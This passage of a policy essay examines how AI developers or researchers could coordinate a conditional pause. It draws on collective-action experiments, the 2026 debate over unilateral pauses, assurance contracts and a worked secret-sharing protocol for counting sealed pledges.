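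Uncertainty about the requirement also made promises less reliable. When the requirement was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 18% to 25% when it was uncertain. Two groups failed despite knowing the requirement, and in each of them a single member bought far fewer chips than pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg then asked how much uncertainty a group can tolerate in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). In theory, cooperation can hold if the range of possible requirements is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, or 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 16 chips. They compared five ranges, with ten groups in each.

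| Chips needed | Groups certain to avert the catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break falls between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the theory predicts. The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match those from 2012 exactly and appear to come from the same groups, so they don't count as a replication.

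An uncertain danger still motivates people more than no danger. *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports that groups bought an average of 49 chips when there was no catastrophe to avert, 77 when the number needed to avert one was uncertain, and 151 when they knew that number.

Later evidence is more mixed. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, ran a similar game with 580 students in Vienna. When members' contributions were added together, uncertainty about the threshold made no significant difference. These students mostly kept their pledges and, unlike those in Magdeburg, had no practice rounds in which to see how others behaved, but Carlsson and colleagues could not establish why their result differed. In a version where every member had to reach the threshold individually, groups usually succeeded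 when they knew the threshold and almost always failed when they didn't.

An AI race is probably closer to this second version, because four careful developers can't make up for a fifth that builds something dangerous. Developers also know less than the students, who at least knew the odds. According to *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds*, uncertainty is most harmful when players don't even know the probabilities.

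Better science might help, but only if it greatly reduces uncertainty about where the danger threshold lies. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell) describes an earlier experiment in which groups received a warning halfway through the game. A warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds by 70% had no effect, but one that narrowed it by 90% more than doubled the chance of avoiding catastrophe. In their newer experiment, with 750 people in groups of five, the warning also revealed that the group would need about 150 tokens instead of about 100. Contributions jumped, but because the groups had aimed too low in the first half, their totals were not significantly different from those of groups that had faced an uncertain requirement of 100 to 200 from the start. Similarly, a frightening AI incident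 might produce real restraint, but too late.

Binding conditional pledges would change these incentives. Suppose each of the ten students in Magdeburg could have signed a pledge to buy all 20 chips if the other nine signed too. If everyone signed, each would spend €11, receive €10 and avoid the catastrophe, losing €1 overall instead of €15. Each student would be pivotal again, even though nobody knew the true requirement, because the pledges would take effect only if all ten signed.

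They would still have to agree on that threshold. When the requirement was uncertain, only about a third of students proposed the safe target of 200 chips, apparently because many thought a lower figure was more credible. Developers might likewise settle on a pause that is easy to sign but too small to work.

### Matching the other side's restraint

A pledge can also do without a threshold. In a matching commitment, each side promises to add restraint in proportion to the other's. Molina, Akçay and colleagues (2020), in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, analyse two countries that emit greenhouse gases and play a game in two stages:

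1. Each country announces a matching factor, which then binds it.
2. Having seen both factors, each country chooses an unconditional cut in its emissions.

A country's total cut is its own unconditional cut plus its matching factor times the other country's unconditional cut. If country 1 has a factor of 2 and country 2 cuts 10 units unconditionally, country 1 has to cut 20 units in response.

Restraint benefits a side more when the other side matches it. Suppose that a side loses 3 by undertaking a unit of restraint, and that each side gains 2 from every unit, whoever undertakes it. A side that acts alone has a net loss of 1. If the other side matches it one for one, it gains 4 from the two units and loses 3, for a net gain of 1.

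Molina and colleagues prove that this game has a single equilibrium level of emissions for each country. Both countries emit less and are better off than they would be without the agreement, and no small adjustment could benefit both further. The total cut may still not be the best one for the two countries together. In equilibrium the matching factors are reciprocals, which fixes the ratio between the cuts. If the factors are 2 and 0.5, for example, country 1 cuts twice as much as country 2, whichever of them makes the unconditional cuts.

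The proof assumes that harm rises smoothly, and at an increasing rate, as total emissions grow. It also assumes that each country chooses only once and can't go back on its matching factor. If both countries could go back on theirs, the first stage wouldn't bind them and emissions would return to their old level. The case of more than two countries is still open, although Molina and colleagues cite experiments in which matching increased contributions in groups of three to six. Countries outside an agreement might also emit more as its members cut back. To prevent this, Molina and colleagues suggest that the agreement could take effect only once every country had signed, but that would again give each country a veto.

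Matching is less fragile than an all-or-nothing threshold. If one side becomes slightly less willing, both sides should do slightly less, whereas under the threshold C's small change of mind ended the whole pause. The two sides also don't need to agree on a target. A fixed ratio could help preserve the leader's lead, though the countries in this model care only about their own gains and losses, not about who is ahead.

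For AI, matching would suit a compute cap better than a pause, since a developer can cut its training compute by a tenth but can't easily pause partially. The parties would need to agree on a baseline to cut from, which is awkward when all of them plan to increase their compute. If the danger has a sharp threshold, matched cuts might not be large enough to get below it. The offers also can't stay sealed throughout, because each side has to see the other's matching factor before it chooses its own cut.

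Graded conditional offers, which name an amount and the total that would trigger it, can stay sealed. If each party submits only one offer, they can get stuck at a low level, because a party that raises its offer alone either gives up more for little return or, if it also demands more from the others, makes the arrangement fail. Reischmann addresses this by letting each party submit two offers. For example, five developers could each offer to cut training compute by 10% if the five cuts add up to 50 percentage points, and by 50% if they add up to 250. If all five submit both offers, they all make the larger cut. If one submits only the smaller offer, they all still cut by 10%.

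## Stopping first, pledging openly or pledging in secret

A developer that wants a joint pause can stop training and hope that its rivals follow, or it can announce that it will stop once they do. Neither option requires cryptography, so a sealed pledge is worth the trouble only if it achieves something that these simpler moves can't.

The earlier example, in which four of five developers would accept a joint pause, shows what that might be. If A, the least demanding, stops first, nobody follows, because B and C each want at least three firms to pause. If A and B stop together, C follows, and then D. When sealed conditions are counted together, nobody has to go first. But the example assumes that A's decision doesn't change anyone else's condition, and the case for stopping first rests largely on the claim that it would.

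### The dispute over stopping first

In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked this strategy in a post called "Against SURA", short for "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their worried employees should quit, even those who work on safety. A worried country should restrict AI even if it expects another country, such as China, to keep racing.

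Alexander objects that safety-minded companies that stop now give away a lead they will need if a global pause never comes. He calls the effort to get a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He prefers Plan A but thinks that it will probably fail, and that many of the futures that turn out well go through Plan C. Buterin (2026) summarizes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*. The safety-minded companies widen their lead, then use it to agree on a pause among themselves when AI is about to become truly dangerous. During that pause they make one system safe, and they release it just before less careful companies catch up.

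Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes a similar argument in economic terms. Precautions such as extra monitoring, or a delay when something looks risky, cost money and time, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes waiting look cheap. (Mechanize, a company that was using the post to recruit engineers, sponsored it. Decker promises that the sponsorship did not affect the views in it.)

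Alexander doesn't object to conditional pauses. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reprints part of his answer to Buterin, where he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. He objects only to the idea that one side should give up if the bargaining fails. For example, he would like every country to sign a disarmament treaty, but doesn't think any country should scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

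Plan C itself depends on a conditional pause, which the leading companies would have to agree to just when each had the most to gain from continuing. Alexander accepts that they might fail to agree. The risk would be smaller if they had exchanged binding pledges well beforehand, when none was so close to winning.

Pace answers Alexander's analogies with others. In one, drug cartels are raising an army to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises its own army to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, should reward the citizens' army or arrest it too. Which comparison fits depends on whether having a careful company in the lead makes anyone safer. If it does, the world loses something when that company stops, but it loses very little if nobody can make superintelligence safe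 in the middle of a race.

Mowshowitz is uncertain about this and concedes that Alexander's best point is the need to plan for the failure of Plan A. But he doubts that calls to stop do much damage to Plan C. He thinks extreme calls might, and he expects reasonable ones to help slightly, though he says the direction of the effect is unclear. He also puts the burden of proof on the builders, because people making something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

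Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C for a different reason. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, and he credits Alexander's own early essays with teaching him this. He argues that Plan C fails this test because any racer can decide that it is the good one and must get ahead, so in practice the plan is equivalent to the openly nationalist case for racing. He holds these views with only medium confidence.

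A conditional pledge does better on Buterin's test. If every developer adopts the rule "stop if the others stop", counting their pledges produces a pause, whereas they all race if the rule is "get ahead, then stop".

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Most of Alexander's criticism applies to a company that stops and stays stopped whatever its rivals do. In the view of Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, this is the weakest version of the idea. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, proposes a limited pause instead:

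- One leading lab says that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller-scale research on capabilities.
- It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. Over time, it works with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and make it compatible with theirs.
- It moves the affected staff to product work and to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and doesn't fire them.
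- If the pause does not lead others to pause, it resumes training.

This limits the loss from a trial pause. One as long as Anthropic's six-week delay might use up much of a developer's lead, but probably not all of it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project recommends something similar for the United States. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would have the United States pause research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei opposes a pause by the American industry alone, but Lifland thinks starting with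 one would help bring China into a deal.

Irving also challenges the assumption behind conditional pledges that they must be easier to obtain than a unilateral pause. The assumption seems logical, since any company willing to stop alone should also be willing to stop with others, and some companies will stop only if others do. But Irving argues that a conditional pledge requires a company to act, or promise to act, on ambiguous evidence about what other parties are doing and why, and that companies don't tend to act on such evidence.

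He has a point, because being willing to do something is different from being able to decide on it. A board that stops its own training runs knows exactly what it has decided, while one that signs a conditional pledge lets events at other companies determine its future research and has to trust that they all mean roughly the same thing by "pause".

A protocol would remove some of this ambiguity. It would compute whether enough developers had pledged, so executives wouldn't have to interpret rivals' blog posts to find out. It couldn't show whether those rivals had actually stopped, which is probably the more important uncertainty.

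But Irving's own plan runs into the same difficulty later. A company that has promised to resume training if nobody follows must judge whether anybody has, and the evidence will be just as ambiguous then. It stays stopped while it tries to find out, however, whereas a company waiting for its condition to be met keeps training.

### Pledging openly

An open conditional pledge needs no new technology and commits nobody to going first. David Krueger, an AI researcher, has proposed a sequence of conditional pauses, first by companies, then between two countries, and finally at the international level. Companies could start with a pause no longer than their lead, and governments could then extend it.

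Openness lets each party respond to the others. Three rival chief executives endorsed Amodei's call to slow down the day he made it. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier, and neither Washington nor Beijing joined in. So within a weekend anyone could see who was in favour and who wasn't, though nobody had promised anything specific.

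Open pledging also lets outsiders find the faults in a pledge before anyone is bound by it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to go below an agreed level until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki himself listed several problems, including that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and that models also improve through methods other than pre-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They still think the limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down. Sealed pledges need this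 kind of public argument too, because the parties have to agree on what they are pledging before they seal it.

An open conditional pledge may not impress anyone. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran survey experiments on climate pledges in ten countries and found that only unconditional pledges raised support abroad. People may hear "we will if you will" as an excuse for doing nothing, a reasonable suspicion when the speaker expects the others to refuse.

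This counts in favour of stopping first, but it is evidence about public opinion. A condition is meant to influence a rival developer, who, unlike the public, can offer restraint in return. Conditions did raise contributions in Reischmann's experiment, perhaps because a computer enforced them, whereas a conditional pledge in an essay is backed only by the writer's reputation.

Critics may also ignore the condition. Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks this. The supporter keeps proposing a pause that binds both the United States and China, but the opponent keeps complaining that China would race ahead while America paused. The supporter would rather discuss the serious worries, such as China refusing to sign or cheating after it signs. The dialogue is a caricature, but a politician who proposes a conditional pause can expect opponents to call it a surrender.

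### Keeping names back until enough people have signed

Lawyers and economists have studied secret conditional pledges mostly as a way to protect individuals. In their 2012 article "Information Escrows", Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed that a third party could store allegations and release them only when specified corroboration arrived. For example, an employee might be afraid to be the only one who complains about a manager. The escrow could hold that employee's complaint until a second employee complained about the same manager, and then pass on both.

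*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) extends the idea to public statements. In a Social Assurance Contract, people sign a fixed text, and an administrator publishes their names together only once enough of them have signed. For example, a university letter might appear only if 200 faculty members signed it, and otherwise the administrator would destroy the letter and the signatures.

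Cashman compares this contract with speaking openly. Some people, the vanguard, will take part under either arrangement, whatever the others do. The rest are undecided. They would like to be on record as supporters but expect retaliation, perhaps from an employer, that weakens as the list of names grows. People who speak openly always get the benefit and face the retaliation, whereas people who sign the contract do so only if the list reaches the publication threshold. Signing also carries a small burden, whether or not the list is published.

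Speaking openly has two equilibria, as assurance contracts do, in which either all the undecided people speak or none do. To predict which will occur, Cashman supposes that each person has slightly different information about how favourable conditions are. When these differences are very small, a person who is indifferent between joining and not joining treats every level of participation by the other undecided people as equally likely. That person joins if joining is better on average across those levels. Each arrangement therefore has a cutoff, and people join only when conditions are better than the cutoff.

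In the paper's main example, conditions run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Vanguard | 10% of the population in the worst conditions, 70% in the best |
| Largest possible coalition | 20% in the worst conditions, 100% in the best |
| Cost of retaliation | 1 minus the coalition's share of the population |
| Value of being named | 0.4 |
| Publication threshold | 60% of the population |
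| Cost of signing | 0.02 |

The undecided speak openly if conditions are above 0.643 and sign the contract if conditions are above 0.618. At 0.63, for instance, the vanguard is about 48% of the population. Nobody else joins it under open expression, but all the undecided sign the contract, and the administrator publishes a list of about 70% of the population.

The contract therefore makes a large difference in a narrow range of conditions. If all conditions from 0 to 1 were equally likely, it would change the outcome only about 2.5% of the time. The numbers are invented, so this isn't a forecast, but it gives some reason to doubt that secrecy will bring out a large amount of hidden support.

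### When the advantage disappears

Cashman also measures the contract's advantage in a different way, by asking how much people must value being named before they will join. In a second example, the vanguard is 20% of the population, everyone could join, and the threshold is 70%. Five-eighths of the undecided people have to sign before the list comes out. Retaliation costs a named person 0.55 on average while the coalition is below the threshold and 0.15 on average above it. Signing costs 0.06. The contract's advantage is then:

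5/8 × (0.55 − 0.15) − 0.06 ÷ 3/8 = 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09

The 0.25 is the value of not being named in too small a coalition. The 0.16 is the signing cost, scaled up because signers always bear it but the list comes out in only three-eighths of cases. People will speak openly if they value being named at more than 0.40, and will sign the contract if they value it at more than 0.31.

If signing cost more than about 0.094, the advantage would be gone. It also vanishes in several other situations:

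- **Numbers offer no protection.** If retaliation is just as severe for a member of a large group, the contract only adds a cost.
- **The vanguard is already big enough.** If it reaches the threshold by itself, there is no risky stretch for the contract to protect people from.
- **Failed lists come out anyway.** Signing is then the same as speaking openly, plus the cost of signing.

The model also works only if the vanguard can reach the threshold by itself in the best conditions. In a very large population no single signature matters, so without such a vanguard nobody could be sure they would benefit from signing. With five developers, one signature can easily decide the outcome, so this requirement matters less.

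Trust in the contract matters more than any of this. Cashman considers the danger that a contract is a trap set up to collect names and pass them to the opposition. With the numbers from the second example, his formula implies that signers would do better to speak openly unless they are about 96% sure that the contract is genuine. Few people would have that much confidence in a stranger's website, or in a custodian whom their employer could sue, and this is the best argument for using cryptography. Cashman sketches a design in which several independent trustees must act together to open the list, so no single administrator could read it after a failure, but he adds that somebody still has to build and audit it.

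People might also sign in bad faith and disown the statement as soon as it appears. If safety requires 60 names and up to 10 signers might recant, the threshold has to be 70. Developers have much less room for such a margin. If a pause needs four of the five leading firms and one might drop out, all five have to pledge.

### What a company or government would want to hide

The signers in Cashman's model are individuals who fear punishment, such as being fired. A company can't be fired, so the model applies to developers only if exposure would hurt them in some other way and the harm would shrink as more of them joined.

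**Investors** fit the model fairly well. Markets dipped after the September statements, and one of Parekh's three main stories about that weekend was how Altman's agreement would affect OpenAI's planned share offering. Investors have good reason to worry if a company slows down alone, but less reason if all its competitors slow down too.

**Bargaining position** can suffer when a developer reveals its terms, even if the pause succeeds. If a developer reveals that it would pause with just one other firm, its rivals learn how little they need to offer. They may ask it for concessions or leave the pausing to others. To prevent this, a protocol would have to hide each party's minimum terms after a success as well as after a failure.

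But a state may gain by showing that it is willing. Lifland wants the United States to pause first so that China will notice. If the main obstacle to a deal is that each government doubts the other's sincerity, hiding the offer makes the problem worse.

**Domestic critics** are probably the greatest concern for governments. A president who offers to restrain American companies and then gets nothing from China gives opponents an easy line of attack. The same president could present a signed agreement as a victory. This is close to Cashman's safety in numbers, except that China's signature alone might provide nearly all the safety.

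Companies and governments would also find it harder than individuals to keep a pledge secret. A professor can sign a letter without telling anyone, but a company would presumably need its chief executive, lawyers and board to approve a pledge to stop training, and a government would involve even more people. Cryptography can protect a submitted pledge, but it can't stop the people involved in approving it from leaking it to a journalist.

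In September, the chief executives of several developers endorsed slowing down, so much of those companies' position is already public. They can still hide their exact terms and whether the endorsements were sincere. Secrecy would be more useful to a company whose leaders had publicly opposed a slowdown but would accept one if everybody joined.

### A walkout by researchers

Employees are much more like Cashman's signers than their companies are. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, asks researchers to pledge to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab sign the same pledge. The proposal leaves N and K to be set after a survey of what researchers would accept. Its provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. "Walking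 away" could mean a holiday, unpaid leave, an unauthorised walkout, or coming to work and doing only safety research.

The inspiration was a moratorium on mirror life, a branch of synthetic biology. Scientists who had pioneered the work agreed to stop because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

Researchers would sign with their real names on a secure website, which would publish the names only if the condition was met. Meanwhile, it would continuously publish the number of signers at each lab under labels such as "Org. A". These tallies would show the public how many researchers were ready to make a sacrifice, and show the signers when a walkout was getting close. The proposal suggests that even a failure might be useful, because if hardly anyone signed, governments would have evidence against letting the industry regulate itself.

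Signers could lose their jobs, and some couldn't afford several months without pay. If they did lose their jobs, those on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. About two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, though some of them will have become citizens or permanent residents. Researchers in China might face consequences worse than unemployment. About a quarter of those who signed the employees' July statement on its first day did so anonymously, even though signing didn't require them to give up anything.

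The unsolved problem is how to prove that a signer works at the lab. Without proof, anybody could inflate the count. The website could email the signer's work address, but the message would pass through the employer's systems. According to the proposal, there is probably no way to verify a work email address without risk. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a signer holds a valid staff credential without revealing whose it is, but the employer, from whom the signers are hiding, normally issues those credentials.

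The condition is also very hard to meet, because every lab on the list must supply N signers, so the staff of any one lab can block the walkout. Dropping the Chinese labs would make it easier, but the proposer wondered whether Western researchers would then still take part. A commenter estimated that the less trustworthy labs were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would also need people from xAI. The commenter also suspected that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposer replied that a walkout would still slow progress, but agreed that researchers might be running out of time to have a major impact.

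### What secrecy gives up

When one developer publicly offers to stop, others may match it, as Altman matched Anthropic's promise on access for outside evaluators. A sealed pledge can't prompt that kind of reply, so its outcome depends on the conditions that the developer and its rivals already hold on the day of the count. An open offer might change those conditions. The walkout's public tallies are an attempt to recover this effect.

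Secrecy also prevents common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. A developer's decision to stop depends partly on what it thinks its rivals expect it to do. A public pledge shapes those expectations immediately, but a sealed pledge does so only if the count succeeds. Cashman's comparison omits this effect because it holds the audience's beliefs fixed, so it may overstate the case for secrecy.

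Secrecy weakens public pressure most of all, because voters, customers and employees can't press a company to join a pause if they don't know that it has refused. Publishing a verified total of pledges without names, which Cashman calls a credible poll, would restore some of the pressure. This works for a faculty of several hundred, but with five developers, most of whose leaders have already given their opinions in public, a total of four might be enough for people to guess which one hadn't pledged.

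The parties could start with a sealed count. If it fails, any of them can still make an open offer or begin a limited pause like Irving's, whereas a developer that has made its terms public can't make them secret again. But all of them would keep training while they organised the count. A developer that thought the danger was only months away would have good reason to stop first and seal a pledge for a longer pause at the same time.

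## How a protocol can count sealed pledges

Suppose each of the five developers is asked whether it would pause for six months if at least four of the five did. A, B, C and D would answer yes, and E would answer no. If they all trusted the same referee, each could send in its answer. The referee would count the answers, announce whether at least four developers said yes, and destroy the answers if fewer did. The information escrow that Ayres and Unkovic proposed works like this.

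American and Chinese developers would struggle to agree on a referee, and a bribe, a court order or a hack could compromise a single referee. Cryptography can instead divide the job among several trustees, none of whom can read an answer alone. The parties first prove who they are and seal their answers. The trustees then add up the answers, compare the total with the threshold, and release the signed pledges only if the total meets it.

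### Proving who is pledging

Each developer needs a digital signature key that the others know belongs to it. The owner signs messages with the secret half, and anyone can check the signatures with the public half. Five companies can exchange public keys at a meeting. Even those that expect to refuse should take part, because a developer that registers only when it has something to pledge reveals that it is pledging. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) recommends early registration for this reason in a system for reporting crimes, where staff might register when they join a company. Similarly, E should send in a sealed "no" rather than stay silent.

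Researchers who pledge to walk out have a harder problem, since they must prove that they work at a lab without the lab finding out. In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Trapp describes three prototypes that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built with Psst, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers:

- An employee connects to a verification server from the office network, through a relay that makes the traffic look like a visit to an ordinary website. The server recognises the company's network and issues a signed token that says so but gives no name.
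- The tool generates a random grocery list, which the employee emails from a work account to a private one and then uploads. The company's mail server signs outgoing messages automatically, so it vouches for the account without learning why.
- A browser extension proves that a site such as LinkedIn has already verified the person's work email, while hiding the address.

These tools make the walkout proposal look too pessimistic in its claim that there was probably no way to verify a work address without risk. But the lab built them for whistleblowers, whose reports a lawyer or journalist will later read. A walkout, by contrast, depends on the number of signers, and one employee with several anonymous tokens might be counted as several employees.

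### Why sealed envelopes are not enough

The obvious way to seal an answer is a commitment scheme. *Three-Party Integer Comparison and Applications* (Ma, Qi and Lv, 2021) uses a version in which a party joins its answer to a long random number and publishes a hash of the two. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a message but nobody can feasibly turn back into it. Without the random number, a rival could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. To open the commitment, the party publishes the answer and the random number, and everyone recomputes the hash.

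In a commit-and-reveal protocol, all the parties publish their commitments and then open them. Nobody can change an answer after seeing the others, but the last party to open can decide not to. Suppose D goes last. It has seen three yeses and knows that its own yes would start the pause. If it has changed its mind, it can leave its commitment unopened and blame a computer failure, and the others can't prove what the commitment contained.

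The scheme also exposes the answers when everyone follows the protocol. If C had answered no, the openings would have shown that A, B and D were willing, which a sealed pledge should hide. So the parties need to learn the result without opening the individual answers.

### Adding answers that nobody can read

Secret sharing makes this possible. Adi Shamir's 1979 method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point doesn't. A developer chooses a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at its answer. It gives the first, second and third trustees the line's height at x = 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Any two trustees can reconstruct the line and find where it crosses the axis.

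The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after division by 11 counts, much as a clock counts hours modulo 12. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the developers might send these shares:

| Developer | Answer | Line | Trustee 1 | Trustee 2 | Trustee 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 + 3x | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 1 + 5x | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 + 2x | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 1 + 9x | 10 | 8 | 6 |
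| E | 0 | 7x | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | **4** | **4 + 4x** | **8** | **1** | **5** |

Trustee 1 received a 4 from A. That 4 could have come from the line 1 + 3x, which means yes, or from 4x, which means no. A picked its slope at random, so both lines are equally likely and the trustee has learned nothing about A's answer.

Each trustee adds up its own column. The three totals lie on the sum of the five lines, which crosses the axis at the sum of the five answers. Any two trustees can now find that sum:

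- Trustees 1 and 2 compute 2 × 8 − 1 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11.
- Trustees 1 and 3 compute (3 × 8 − 5) ÷ 2. The 19 in the brackets is 8 modulo 11, and half of that is 4.
- Trustees 2 and 3 compute 3 × 1 − 2 × 5 = −7, which is also 4 modulo 11.

The modulus must be a prime larger than the number of developers, or a high count could wrap round and look like a low one. Real systems use primes with dozens of digits.

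Once the developers have sent their shares, they have nothing more to do. None can see the others' answers before settling its own or withhold its answer at the end. Shi, Chung and Wu (2022), in *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design?*, describe a similar benefit in auctions for space on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. With secure multi-party computation, bidders must choose their bids before seeing anyone else's, and nobody can deviate from the rule that picks the winners.

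### Hiding the count

The developers need to know whether the threshold was reached, but not the total. If C refused, the total would be 3. A would learn that two of its four rivals had been willing, and could start guessing which two. Cashman calls it "failure privacy" when a failed contract publishes no names, and "attempt privacy" when outsiders don't learn the failed count either, or even that anybody tried. Five large companies probably can't conceal that they held a count, but they can conceal the total. (Even a bare yes or no can tell a party something about its rivals.)

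The trustees therefore need a secure comparison, a computation that outputs only whether one number is at least as large as another. Call the total s. With five developers and a threshold of four, the trustees can compute

r × (s − 4) × (s − 5)

where r is a random number from 1 to 10 that no single trustee knows. If s is 4 or 5, the result is 0. If s is between 0 and 3, the result is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, so it doesn't reveal which total produced it. The trustees open this one number and nothing else.

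Multiplying is harder than adding, because the trustees can't do it separately. Their shares of the total are 8, 1 and 5. If each trustee multiplies its share minus 4 by its share minus 5, the results are 1, 1 and 0 modulo 11. These points lie on a parabola, not a line, so it takes all three to find where it crosses the axis. Here the answer is 3 × 1 − 3 × 1 + 0 = 0, as it should be. In practice the trustees keep these points secret and exchange messages that turn the parabola back into a fresh random line, then multiply by r in the same way. So any two trustees can recover a total, but all three have to cooperate to compare it with the threshold.

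The same method can work when developers have different minimums. Each developer shares one answer for every possible size of pause. A, which would join a pause of two or more developers, enters 0 for a pause of one and 1 for the other four sizes. The trustees test the sizes from the largest down, as before, and stop at four. They then open only the answers for a pause of four to find out who is in it. This protects A's bargaining position, because D learns that A has joined but not that A would have settled for one partner.

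Conditions based on shares of computing power involve larger numbers, which soon make the formula unwieldy. A threshold of 80% would need 21 brackets, one for each whole percentage from 80 to 100. Ma and colleagues instead compare two secret numbers digit by digit. The larger number is the one with the larger digit at the first place where they differ. The two parties perform this check on encrypted digits and then shuffle the results, so a judge learns which number is larger but not which digit decided it.

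### Releasing the pledges

A successful count is not much use without signed pledges that the parties can show to each other or to a court. Before the count, each developer therefore signs the agreed text, encrypts it, and divides the encryption key among the trustees. If the count succeeds, the trustees combine their pieces of the keys and release the pledges of everyone in the pause. If the count fails, they delete their pieces. Arun and colleagues store allegations in the same way.

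### Answers that break the rules

Nothing so far forces a developer to enter 0 or 1. Suppose E enters 10, which is the same as −1 modulo 11. The total falls from 4 to 3, the pause fails, and nobody knows why. Or suppose C and D refuse and E enters 2. Only A and B have pledged, but the total is 4 and the trustees announce a pause.

The trustees can catch this by computing x × (x − 1) for each answer x. The result is 0 if the answer is 0 or 1. For E's 10 it is 90, which is 2 modulo 11. Alternatively, each developer can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the trustees that the answer is 0 or 1 but doesn't show which.

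A developer can also send inconsistent shares. If E gave trustee 3 a 0 instead of a 10, that trustee's total would be 6, and the recovered count would be 4, 9 or 2, depending on which two trustees combined their totals. In verifiable secret sharing, which Arun and colleagues use, the sender also publishes commitments that let each trustee check that its share lies on the same line as the others.

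Finally, a developer might enter a 1 but encrypt a blank page instead of the pledge. To rule this out, the developer has to prove that the encrypted text is the agreed pledge with a valid signature. Tiwari, Eldridge and Green, in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Blueprints for Threshold Comparison*, study a related tool for private cryptocurrencies. A user attaches a verifiable escrow to each payment, and an authority can read the user's details only if the payment is above a set amount.

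None of these proofs shows that a developer means to keep its pledge.

### Prying, cheating and colluding

Cryptographers describe a protocol's security by the kind of attacker it can withstand. A semi-honest attacker follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious attacker may do anything, including entering a 10. Arun and colleagues assume that corrupt servers are "malicious but cautious", meaning that they cheat only where the others won't catch them.

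Ma and colleagues offer one protocol for semi-honest competitors and another for malicious ones, but these labels can mislead. Even the "semi-honest" competitors may enter false numbers or quit halfway, and both protocols assume that the judge follows the rules and doesn't collude with a competitor. Designers of a pause that involves rival states with intelligence services would be reckless not to assume malicious attackers.

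In the example, one corrupt trustee learns nothing, but two who collude can read every answer. Adding trustees can make the protocol tolerate more colluders. Five trustees can withstand two colluders if the developers use curves that take three points to determine, and nine can withstand four if the curves take five points. The developers could act as their own trustees, though any three of the five could then secretly unseal the other two firms' answers.

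More trustees help only if they are independent. Arun and colleagues suggest spreading them across different organisations, political systems and places. IPTF's *Resilient Civic Participation*, a petition design from a privacy project of the Ethereum network, assumes that anyone a subpoena can reach will eventually receive one. By that standard, three trustees in California are hardly better than one. Shared software is another weakness, because a single bug could expose all the trustees at once. Arun and colleagues suggest running several independently written versions and halting if their outputs differ.

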